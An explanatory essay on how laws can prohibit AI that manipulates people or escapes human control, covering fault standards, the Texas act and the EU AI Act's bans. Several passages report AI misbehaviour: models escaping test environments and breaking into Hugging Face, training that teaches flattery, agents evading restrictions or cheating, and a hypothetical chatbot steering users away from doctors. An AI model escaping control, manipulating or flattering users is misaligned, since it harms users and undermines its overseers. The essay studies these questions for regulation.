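# Legal prohibitions on AI that escapes human control or manipulates people: drafting and assessment

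## What a legal ban on an AI behaviour is made of

A legal ban on an AI behaviour forbids companies, and sometimes individuals, to build, supply or use an AI system that acts in a specified way. Legislators have recently directed such bans at systems that manipulate people and systems that escape their operators' control. The European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain forms of manipulation since February 2025. In October 2026 New York's governor signed a law listing things that a chatbot may not do with a child, which applies from 1 January 2027. Bans on systems that escape control are still only proposals. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects bills in the British Parliament and the US Congress with growing fears of such an escape.

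An AI system can manipulate people or escape human control even if nobody designed it to. Much existing law depends on what a wrongdoer meant or knew, so a drafter who borrows its wording may produce a ban that almost nobody breaches. Whether that happens depends on how the drafter fills in a few standard parts of the ban.

### The parts of a prohibition

A rule against misleading advertising has all of these parts. An invented and much simplified one might run: *A trader must not publish an advertisement that makes a false claim about a product, whether or not the trader knew it was false, if the claim is likely to make an ordinary buyer purchase something they would otherwise have left on the shelf. Obvious exaggeration is exempt. The penalty is a fine of up to €50,000.*

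| Part | Question it settles | In the advertising clause |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Who must obey? | Traders |
| Regulated act | What must the addressee do before the rule applies? | Publish an advertisement |
| Forbidden behaviour | What makes the act wrongful? | A false claim about a product |
| Fault standard | What must a court find about the addressee's state of mind or care? | Nothing; an honest mistake is no defence |
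| Causal link | What must lead to what? | The claim must be likely to bring about the purchase |
| Harm threshold | How bad must the result be? | One unwanted purchase is enough |
| Exceptions | What stays lawful anyway? | Obvious exaggeration |
| Sanction | What follows a breach? | A fine |

Changing one part of a ban changes what it covers. Adding "knowingly" exempts a trader who repeats a supplier's false figure in good faith, and requiring a loss of at least €500 excludes most supermarket advertising.

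AI laws and bills differ on nearly every row. The EU's AI Act binds providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional capacity. In its 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, which do not bind the courts, the European Commission explains that a company can be both, but that an employee who follows the company's procedures is not a deployer. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill still in committee, would also apply to individuals. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, certain company decision-makers, and people with no tie to any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations.

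The regulated act determines when the law starts to apply. In the EU, that act is placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. Free releases count, and so does access through an API, which lets other software call the system. The US bill would ban development itself. Texas already does this for some systems. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) describes a state law, in force since the start of 2026, against developing AI that encourages suicide, self-harm, violence or crime. However, the law also has an intent test.

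The texts also differ sharply on causation and harm. The European Commission reads the EU ban as requiring a plausible causal chain from the technique to a distorted decision, and from that decision to significant harm. EU consumer law on misleading and aggressive practices does not require significant harm. Judging by The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, New York's list for minors seems to require no causal chain, so an operator would be in breach if its chatbot told a child it had human emotions, whatever the child did next.

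Sanctions range from fines to dissolution. A company that breaches the EU ban risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that the state's attorney general will be able to seek money, the shutdown of the chatbot and the destruction of data. The US bill includes a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* calls a "corporate death penalty". A heavy sanction also affects how people read the rest of a clause. The European Commission argues for reading the EU prohibitions narrowly, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

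In the advertising clause, the trader both publishes the advertisement and makes the false claim. With AI, a company performs the regulated act, but a system displays the forbidden behaviour, perhaps months later and towards somebody the company has never heard of. The drafter has to connect that act to the behaviour, and this causes most of the difficulty in these laws.

### Manipulation, persuasion and control

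Manipulation is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's own judgement, whereas persuasion offers reasons and lets the person decide. The EU ban does not cover lawful persuasion, so the European Commission had to explain how to distinguish the two. Manipulation is mostly covert, often exploits psychological weaknesses, and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense. Persuasion is open about its aims and supplies accurate information. For example, a system manipulates shoppers if it secretly reads their emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy, but not if it reads their emotions with their knowledge to give them better support. Consent also matters, so a language course may use subliminal cues if the learner knows about them and freely agrees.

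A system can show some marks of manipulation but not others. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. The technique works below awareness, but the user benefits. The guidelines leave this chatbot outside the ban because significant harm is unlikely, so the harm threshold settles a case that the definition of manipulation leaves unclear.

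The line between persuasion and manipulation is also unclear for emotional appeals. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* reports a classification by the legal researcher Théo Antunes in which persuasion means convincing someone through logical reasoning. The Commission lets persuasion appeal to the emotions as well. Many charity appeals would not count as persuasion under Antunes's definition. Under the Commission's, a companion chatbot (a conversational system designed or used to sustain a social or emotional relationship) that openly pleads with a lonely user to stay might count, unless its show of feeling is treated as deception. New York avoids the question for minors by forbidding emotional appeals outright.

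Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser) may keep working after an instruction to stop, or may leave the environment its operators set up for it. OpenAI's models did the latter in July 2026, when they got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

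Manipulation and loss of control call for different drafting. Manipulation involves a victim, a decision and usually a loss, so a drafter can borrow from consumer law. Loss of control means that people can no longer intervene, which may not have harmed anyone yet, and by the time significant harm has occurred a ban may be of little use. That is probably why the British and American bills define forbidden systems more by their capability, meaning what a system can do when pushed, than by harm already done. The drawback is that such a definition may cover a system with no propensity to escape, meaning one that would not tend to do so unprompted.

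### Where AI strains the scheme

A language model's behaviour comes from training; developers don't write it line by line. They first train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, leaves the network able to imitate the kinds of influence found in that writing, including sales talk and emotional blackmail. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or other models score them, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm responds only to the score, so if raters give better marks to answers that agree with them, the model flatters more often, even though no one at the company asked for it. Something similar can happen with an agent scored on finishing tasks, because getting around a restriction gets the same score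 as following a permitted route unless the scorer notices.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, traces a system's ultimate objectives to the provider's pretraining and reinforcement learning, but also to its deployer's instructions, its users' prompts and its accumulated memories, a mixture "that no human fully controls or observes". The UK's AI Security Institute has studied one result, which it calls cheating, in which a model does something outside its task or against rules it was given. The institute's research suggests that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

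However, developers can foresee some behaviour they do not intend. A developer who has seen a scoring method produce flattery in one model can expect it to do the same in the next, so continuing to use the method is a choice. The European Commission accordingly expects providers to install feasible and proportionate safeguards against prohibited behaviour that they can reasonably foresee.

A second difficulty is that the law addresses people and companies, while the behaviour is a model's. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that an AI system cannot satisfy the mental-state elements of a crime such as intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Corporate criminal liability does not solve this, because it still requires a culpable human whose intent the court can attribute to the firm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers two solutions, which are to attribute the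 designer's indirect intent to the chatbot or to use the lower civil standard of negligence. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes one approach that adapts legal concepts to machines, for instance through a "reasonable robot" standard, and another in which developers design agents to refrain from anything that would be a legal wrong if a human did it.

*How to Count AIs* goes furthest, arguing that the law must penalise the AI itself because a competent agent will avoid conduct that would set back its own goals. That may be true of agents with stable goals that a court could identify, but it is a lot to assume of systems whose objectives change with a prompt. The EU Act and the New York statutes instead apply to the people and companies responsible for AI systems, whom financial penalties can deter.

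The third strain concerns where the behaviour takes place. The EU Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, and the European Commission accepts that developers may try out manipulative techniques in that phase. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This line is sensible for manipulation, because a manipulative technique, like a false advertisement, can have little effect until it reaches the public.

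The EU's testing exemption is a bad fit for a ban on loss of control, because it could exclude the incidents that lawmakers now cite in support of such a ban. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test. So did three intrusions by models from Anthropic, another developer, according to Mondaq, which reports that the models reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner. The same hacking would have been an exercise if the network had been sealed.

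### Ban, duty to manage, duty to report

News reports often call any strict AI law a ban, a label that covers three different legal responses. To see how they differ, suppose a companion chatbot urges a fifteen-year-old to keep their conversations secret from adults.

Under a ban, an operator breaks the law by offering a chatbot that produces this output, which New York's list covers. Even an operator with excellent procedures is in breach, unless the ban has a fault standard that excuses operators who took care.

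A duty to manage a risk instead requires precautions, and the breach lies in not taking them. New York's earlier companion law imposes this kind of duty. According to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025), operators must look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer the user to a crisis centre, and remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Compliance depends on whether the operator takes these steps, regardless of how any conversation turns out.

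Under a duty to report, a company breaks the law by failing to report an event, even if the event itself is not an offence. A 2025 New York statute gives larger AI companies 72 hours to report incidents of "critical harm", or evidence of an increased risk of it (Stieber, 2026, *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children*). The statute also requires them to write and publish safety protocols, which is a duty to manage, so one law can impose both duties. Combining a ban with a duty to report is more awkward, because a company that reports a breach supplies evidence against itself.

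As of December 2026, manipulation is subject to bans and duties to manage. The EU ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and has been enforceable since 2 August 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026). The Texas ban is in force, and New York's ban for minors takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's companion law, which imposes a duty to manage, took effect in November 2025. In September 2026 California enacted a duty for chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit. No ban on loss of control is in force in the EU, Britain or the United States, and only Britain and the United States have bills, but there are duties to manage and to report. California's SB 53, in force, requires frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, as defined by a threshold of computing power and sometimes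 also revenue) to report critical safety incidents, including certain losses of control. New York's 72-hour rule applies from 1 January 2027. Article 55 of the EU Act, applicable since August 2025, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. Reporting is the weakest of the three kinds of rule for manipulation, since deceiving a single user would hardly amount to "critical harm" in New York.

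The American rules may not last in this form. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that attempts to override state AI laws had produced no federal statute by 29 November 2026. But the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are duties to manage and to report. It would spare protections for minors, so New York's chatbot ban would probably survive. The state's 72-hour rule might depend on whether Congress adopts the version that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined in November, which would let stricter state laws stand.

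## Fault standards, from intent to effect

Whether a ban covers behaviour that nobody planned depends mostly on its fault standard. Lawyers usually distinguish five.

| Fault standard | What the regulator must prove | Evidence that usually proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The company wanted the behaviour or its result | Design documents, instructions to staff, marketing plans |
| Knowledge | The company knew that the behaviour was happening or was practically certain to happen | Complaints, test results, internal messages |
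| Recklessness | The company was aware of a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead | Warnings that managers read and overrode |
| Negligence | A reasonable company in the same position would have prevented the behaviour | Industry practice, published research, cheap precautions that the company skipped |
| Strict liability | The behaviour happened, and caused harm if the rule requires harm | Chat logs, repeat tests |

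*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains that recklessness is often the lowest standard for a crime, while negligent harm mostly leads to civil claims. A reckless person must be aware of the risk, but the court decides by an outside standard whether the risk was acceptable. The Model Penal Code, a template for US criminal statutes, requires "a gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. The US superintelligence bill attaches prison terms to reckless violations.

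### A wellness chatbot under each standard

Suppose a company trains a wellness chatbot to maximise engagement, measured in minutes of conversation per week. Users who see a doctor about a symptom tend to stop discussing it with the chatbot. Replies that play the symptom down therefore score better, and training makes them more common. Nobody at the company asked for such replies. The chatbot launches in January. In April an analyst reads a sample of conversations and tells her manager that the chatbot often advises people with chest pain not to bother a doctor. The manager postpones a fix because it would shorten conversations. In June a user who followed the advice has a heart attack.

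Suppose the law forbids AI systems that discourage people from seeking medical care. Under strict liability, the company is in breach as soon as the chatbot talks somebody out of an appointment, which could be on its first day. The regulator needs little more than the chat logs to prove it. If the ban also requires physical harm, the company is not in breach until June, when the harm occurs.

A regulator applying a negligence standard could also go back to January, but it would have to show that a reasonable company would have caught the problem before launch. It might point to research on the side effects of engagement training, or to the low cost of a test with a few hundred simulated patients. The company would answer that it could foresee some side effects but not this one. The result depends on how specifically a company must foresee the behaviour. If it is enough to foresee that the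 chatbot might put engagement ahead of users' health, the regulator should win.

The company becomes reckless in April, when the manager learns of the risk and keeps the chatbot running to protect the engagement figures. It also has knowledge by then, because the analyst has seen the behaviour in the logs. If she had reported only a suspicion, the company could be reckless without having knowledge. Under a knowledge standard, a company that never reads its chat logs may stay within the law for longer than one that does. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they need evidence that the company suspected something.

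Under an intent standard, the company may never be in breach, because the manager wanted longer conversations and only tolerated the bad advice. But *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) points to a rule in US tort law that treats people as having desired a result if they went ahead knowing it was substantially certain. Under that rule, the company might count as intending the harm from April onward. A drafter who writes only "intentionally" leaves a court to decide whether the rule applies.

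### Intent in the Texas act

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, uses an intent standard. The act's text, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, forbids a person to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to physically harm themselves (including by suicide), harm another person, or engage in criminal activity. This is most naturally read as requiring intent from whoever develops or deploys the system, although the wording attributes the intent to the "manner".

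The wellness chatbot probably falls outside this ban whatever the company intended, because advising someone not to see a doctor is hard to describe as encouraging physical self-harm. But suppose the same training produced a chatbot that encouraged a user with an eating disorder to starve herself. The Texas attorney general would still have to prove that the company developed or deployed the chatbot with the aim of encouraging self-harm, and the company's aim was engagement. The act therefore does not cover behaviour the company did not intend, and the conversation, however appalling, is evidence only of what the chatbot did.

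The attorney general could argue that the company's aim changed in April, when it knew about the behaviour and left the chatbot running. The act makes that argument difficult. A defendant is not liable if it discovers a violation through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, or through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework. Read literally, the act could let the analyst's report both prove the company's knowledge and supply its defence. The defence does not expressly require the company to fix the problem.

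Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and must first notify the company and wait 60 days. The attorney general cannot sue if the company cures the violation, documents the cure and changes its policies where necessary. After the 60 days, the penalty for a violation that cannot be cured is between $80,000 and $200,000.

The act gives the attorney general some useful powers of investigation. Once a consumer complains through the office's website, the office can demand a description of the system's purpose, the metrics the company uses to evaluate it, its known limitations and the company's monitoring. In the wellness case, the metrics would show that the company rewarded long conversations. That would be good evidence of negligence but would do little to prove that the company aimed to encourage self-harm.

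An earlier Texas bill would have set a broader rule. AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024), a copy of that bill in a database of AI legislation, contains a manipulation ban modelled on the EU's, covering techniques with "the objective or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. The bill never became law. Capriglione's *H.B. No. 149*, which did, replaced this wording with a ban on systems "intentionally developed or deployed" to encourage harm or crime, and the final text kept the intent requirement. The rule on sexual deepfakes also narrowed. The earlier bill would have banned systems capable of producing unlawful deepfakes, whereas the act bans only systems that a person develops or distributes with the "sole intent" of producing or distributing such deepfakes, or helping to produce them. The developer of a general-purpose image generator can hardly have that sole intent,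 because the generator has many other uses.

The rewritten act still presumes, unless the state proves otherwise, that a company used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", but none of its bans mentions reasonable care. The earlier bill required reasonable care from developers and deployers, and a company that met its duties gained the presumption. The sentence looks like a remnant of that negligence scheme in a statute that now depends on intent.

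### Looking for intent elsewhere

A legislature that wants to keep an intent standard might look for intent outside the company's plans. Corporations have no minds of their own, so the law already looks elsewhere for their intent. *Operational Agency* describes two methods. Under *respondeat superior*, a company answers for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, and the US Supreme Court accepted this for crimes in 1909. Under senior-officer attribution, a court treats the intent of high-level officials as the company's.

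In the wellness case, these doctrines can attribute the analyst's and her manager's knowledge to the company from April, but not an intention to keep people away from doctors, because no employee has one.

A court might instead treat the chatbot as the employee. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that, under common law, a computer program cannot be a legal agent and is an instrument of the people who use it. The paper also considers treating agency as a matter of degree, so that the law of agency would apply more readily to more autonomous systems. Even then, a court would need to find that the chatbot had an intention. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that this departs from two thousand years of practice, in which non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, have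 always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

When a crime requires a guilty mind, which a machine does not have, prosecutors may charge the person most directly involved. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving test vehicle in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame, since investigators found that distraction had kept her from monitoring the road. But the criminal case did not cover Uber's decisions about how to build and test the car.

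Other writers look for something like intent in the AI system itself. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They draw on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies, and they apply the factors to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. They do not think this requires giving AI systems legal personhood. *Operational Agency* uses observable features as stand-ins for mental states: how far a system pursues a goal (for intent), how far it predicts consequences (for foresight), and what safety measures it has (for the standard of care). It proposes that courts use these features as evidence about the people who made and used the system.

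To apply this approach to the wellness chatbot, an investigator might run hundreds of conversations with simulated users and check whether the chatbot argues more strongly against seeing a doctor when a user seems about to leave. If it does, the bad advice serves the goal the company trained it to pursue. That would be valuable evidence because it connects the harm to a company decision, but it would not show that the company wanted the harm. The Texas act applies to the person who develops or deploys a system, so an intention found in the chatbot would not be enough.

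The company's instructions are no better a guide to what a system will do. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) observes that no specification for a complex agent can be precise enough to guarantee its behaviour, so a provider can sincerely instruct a chatbot to put health first and still release one that does not. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* itself accepts that courts may decide algorithms are incapable of the higher forms of intent. In that case, prohibitions would have to rely mostly on the lower fault standards.

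### Agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin accept that today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense and argue that the law should stop depending on such intentions. They compare AI programs to agents that act on people's behalf and create risks. They propose that the law presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they propose that it instead require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program.

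They would keep existing stricter duties. A company that uses AI to do the work of a fiduciary, someone who must put a client's interests first, would owe the same standard of care as a human fiduciary. Otherwise, companies could lower their duties by replacing staff with software.

One of Ayres and Balkin's examples is a language model that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. They argue that a court should compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does not research or check anything. In their view, the model's designers should choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test for known risks and update the system when new risks appear. The designers should also warn users, but a warning does not excuse a poor design.

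This approach would reach the wellness company in January if a reasonable developer would have tested what engagement training did to medical advice. It fits that case better than any of the attempts to find intent, because the company's failing was to choose a measure of success without checking its effects. But it is mainly a proposal for legislators, because courts could not easily adopt it on their own. Applying it to the Texas act would mean reading "intentionally" as "unreasonably", which a court is unlikely to do in a statute with penalties when the legislature chose the stricter wording.

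### The EU's safeguards test

EU legislators have adopted something close to it for two kinds of content. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adds two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, and the bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

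The new Article 5(1a) sets the fault standards. A provider may not place such a system on the market or put it into service if producing the material is "the intended purpose of the AI system". This intent standard covers apps that companies sell for undressing people in photographs.

Under the safeguards test, a provider is also in breach, whatever it intended, if its system meets two conditions. First, the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" must make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". Second, the system must lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that "reliably prevent" the material, taking reasonably foreseeable misuse into account, and "correct observed or reported misuse".

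A deployer's use of a system breaches the bans only if it is "for the purpose of generating or manipulating" the material. According to recital 12, accidental generation by a deployer does not count, even if the provider should have installed better safeguards. The article therefore applies an objective standard to providers, who can redesign the system, and an intent standard to deployers, who usually cannot. This division seems sensible, although some deployers configure a system so heavily that they control much of its behaviour.

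A regulator can apply the test to providers without reading their internal emails. It can show that an output is reproducible by repeatedly entering the same kinds of prompts. It can use published research and the provider's own test results to show that the output was foreseeable, and it can compare the provider's safeguards with those of competitors. The reproducibility requirement protects a provider whose system produced one image that nobody can obtain again. A provider also has some protection if somebody retrains its open model to remove the safeguards, because that would normally be a significant technical modification. It does not have that protection if a user gets round a filter with a cleverly worded prompt.

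Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering content and detecting abuse. It describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article's phrase, "reliably prevent", sounds stricter. A provider whose filter fails once in ten thousand attempts would want a court to follow the recital, but recitals only help interpret an article and cannot override it.

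The safeguards test resembles negligence, but a regulator does not have to find a victim or prove a loss, because the breach is supplying the system without adequate protection. Regulators can therefore act before the damage is done, which matters for images that people can copy endlessly.

The test in Article 5(1a) applies only to the two new bans. The ban on manipulation keeps its separate test, which covers a practice that has either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The AI Act does not ban systems that escape human control.

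If legislators extended the test to manipulation, the wellness company would probably be in breach from launch, since testers could reproduce the bad advice and the company had no safeguard against it. An employer that offered the chatbot to its staff in good faith would not be in breach. The test would be harder to apply to manipulation than to intimate images, because a regulator can usually recognise an intimate image by looking at it, whereas advice to skip the doctor is harmful for chest pain and sensible for a mild cold. The test could also miss loss of control, because an escape that happens once in ten thousand runs could be a disaster and still not count as a reproducible outcome.

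### Fairness, expertise and the chilling of development

The main objection to effect-based standards is that they punish companies for behaviour the companies did not choose and could not entirely prevent. This has some force because no specification can guarantee how a complex system will behave. The usual reply is that the provider chose the training method, earns the revenue and is the only party able to change the model. It defends negligence and the safeguards test well, because under both a company that takes every reasonable precaution commits no breach. Recital 14 of the EU regulation relies on the same limit to defend the new bans as proportionate. The reply is less convincing for strict liability, under which a careful company pays as much as a careless one. Strict liability is easier to justify when the payment compensates a victim, as in product liability, than when it is a fine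 meant to punish.

Some governments worried about predictability. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) compiles member states' views from March. Finland objected that adding prohibited practices would reduce predictability and delay the law, though it was mainly concerned about the timetable. Ireland supported the new ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. With words such as "adequate", Ireland's concern may last longer than Finland's.

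Judges may also struggle to decide what is reasonable. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that assessing an AI system's outputs requires expertise in machine learning that most judges and juries lack. It proposes examining the system's structure instead, such as whether an agent must get confirmation before it acts and whether it keeps logs that allow investigators to reconstruct what happened. These features are easier to check, and they suit an agent that spends a user's money. They would be less useful for the wellness chatbot, because its harm lies in the conversation itself.

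Experts can sometimes supply knowledge that a court lacks. In October 2023, a self-driving Cruise car dragged a trapped pedestrian after a collision. Investigators established that its sensors had tracked her, but its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over. They had found a specific design failure, which is what a negligence claim needs, although *Operational Agency* presents the case as one that negligence analysis is poorly equipped to handle. Investigators would be less likely to find one faulty step in a language model, so they would have to rely more on repeated tests.

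The other common objection is that liability discourages useful development. The legal scholar Dickinson argues against strengthening the law for the future, saying that the future needs protection from the law. Ayres and Balkin respond to a narrower version of the objection, about speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for making threats had understood that the statements were threatening, because people unsure where the legal line falls may censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin reply that AI programs have no liberty to protect and do not censor themselves out of fear. They add that listeners' interest in AI speech would not justify a subjective standard either, since the law does not excuse deliberate defamation just because people wanted to hear it.

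This reply is incomplete, because the company that pays the penalty can be deterred. A cautious provider might make its wellness chatbot refuse all questions about symptoms, even when the right answer is to call an ambulance. Ayres and Balkin offer a better answer in their discussion of copyright, a safe harbour for companies that have put enough effort into reducing the risk, so that a court need not examine every output. The safeguards test could have a similar effect if regulators explain which safeguards are enough. At present the recital refers to the state of the art, which changes as competitors improve their filters.

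Intent and knowledge standards can discourage useful work too. A company that studies how its chatbot treats sick users may create evidence that it knew about a problem, so its lawyers may advise against the study. The Texas defence for companies that discover violations through testing removes much of that risk, but it does so by protecting some companies that knew what their systems were doing.

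## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people into decisions that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that harm people by exploiting their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025. The Act does not define most of their key terms, so the main source on their meaning is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission published the text in February 2025 and adopted it that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, dates the versions in all official EU languages to 29 July 2025.

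### What a regulator must prove

Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator must prove four things:

1. A company placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

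The Future of Privacy Forum counts the plausible causal link between technique, behaviour and harm as a fifth condition, because the guidelines analyse it separately.

The first condition is usually easy to meet. "Use" covers any moment after release and includes misuse that the provider could not have foreseen. A shop that turns an ordinary sales chatbot into a manipulative one is therefore in breach even if its contract with the provider forbids this. The ban also applies to open-source systems, which the Act otherwise largely exempts, and to foreign providers whose systems produce output used in the EU.

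Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, such as through images shown too briefly to notice or speech hidden under other sounds. The European Commission also counts drawing a user's attention away from something and altering a user's sense of time as subliminal, which stretches the word's ordinary meaning. Manipulative techniques can fall under the ban even if the target notices them, provided the target cannot resist them. One example is background audio that makes users anxious enough to change what they do.

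Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. Article 50 separately requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Disclosure lowers the risk of deception, but a chatbot that discloses this can still give false information about other things. The wellness chatbot from the previous section would probably count as deceptive, because it falsely reassures people with chest pain.

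An AI system materially distorts a person's behaviour when it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. Few users know much about these effects on their behaviour. Regulators normally consider an average member of the targeted group, a benchmark from consumer law, but they may consider one particular person if the system tailors its messages to individuals.

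The European Commission adds that the distortion need not have happened yet, as long as the system is likely to cause it or capable of doing so. This reading also comes from consumer law, but the wording of the AI Act supports it less well. In Article 5(1)(a), the words "reasonably likely" qualify the harm, whereas the clause on distortion refers to "causing" people to take a decision. A defendant could argue that, unless someone intended the distortion, the regulator must find at least one person whose decision changed. If a court agreed, regulators would often have to wait until a system had distorted someone's decision before they could act.

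The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Serious injury or encouragement to commit suicide is enough, but bruises and passing discomfort are too minor. For harm between these extremes, the European Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and whether it accumulates. Accumulation matters for companion chatbots because emotional dependence may develop over months of conversations that each look harmless.

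Small losses spread over many people are harder to classify. Suppose a shopping assistant tricks two million customers into spending €10 more than they otherwise would. The scale counts towards significance, but under the guidelines the effect on each individual should also be material and significant. The practice is therefore probably outside the ban despite the total loss of €20 million, although consumer law may cover it.

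The causal link must be plausible by scientific or other objective standards. Harm does not count if the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee its cause, such as when a user becomes depressed because of events in their private life. To show this link in the wellness case, a regulator might use the chat logs, the user's account of why he cancelled his appointment, and a cardiologist's opinion that earlier treatment would have prevented the heart attack.

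### Objective, effect and the word "purposefully"

Under the objective-or-effect test, a regulator can prove either that somebody aimed at the distortion or that the technique produces it. The European Commission accepts that the objective may belong to the provider, the deployer or the AI system itself, because the Act's definition of an AI system refers to "implicit objectives". The objective also differs from the system's official intended purpose, since providers do not state manipulation as a purpose in their sales material.

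The guidelines illustrate the effect part of the test with a well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise excessively without rest or water. Although the provider wanted users to be healthy, the ban still covers the chatbot if some users will foreseeably follow the advice and suffer serious harm, and the provider took no appropriate measures to prevent it.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques intended to change behaviour, and amendments from the European Parliament led to a text that also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques and unintended effects. But the final text describes the manipulative techniques as "purposefully" manipulative, which has caused a dispute about whether intent matters.

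The European Commission states in paragraph 69 of its guidelines that the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". It attributes such manipulation to imitation of the training data and to reinforcement learning that rewards a model for manipulating its raters.

Several scholars instead read "purposefully" as requiring proof of a purpose. *Manipulation and the AI Act* considers attributing a designer's indirect intent to a chatbot, which would be unnecessary if nobody's intent mattered. The wording supports this reading, because legislators could have written only "manipulative techniques", and behaviour that a model acquired by accident is not purposeful in any ordinary sense. The size of the fines also favours a narrow reading, which the Commission itself recommends in paragraph 57.

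A requirement of intent would not make the words "or the effect" pointless, because "purposefully" describes the technique and "effect" describes the result. Suppose a designer makes a companion chatbot plead with users whenever they say goodbye, hoping to gain a few minutes per conversation, and some users become so attached that they stop seeing their friends. The designer chose the technique deliberately but did not intend that effect, so both expressions have a function even if the scholars are right. The Commission points out that nobody needs to intend harm, but that does little to settle whether they must intend to manipulate, since this designer meant to manipulate users without meaning to harm them.

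A better argument for the Commission's conclusion is that a technique is purposeful if the system uses it because it serves one of the system's goals, such as a higher score in training. The word "purposefully" then excludes accidents but still covers learned strategies that nobody planned. Some judges will find it artificial to attribute a purpose to software, but the Act's definition of AI systems already attributes objectives to them. The Commission's conclusion also fits a law that works like product safety legislation, so it seems the better reading. It is still advice, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the matter.

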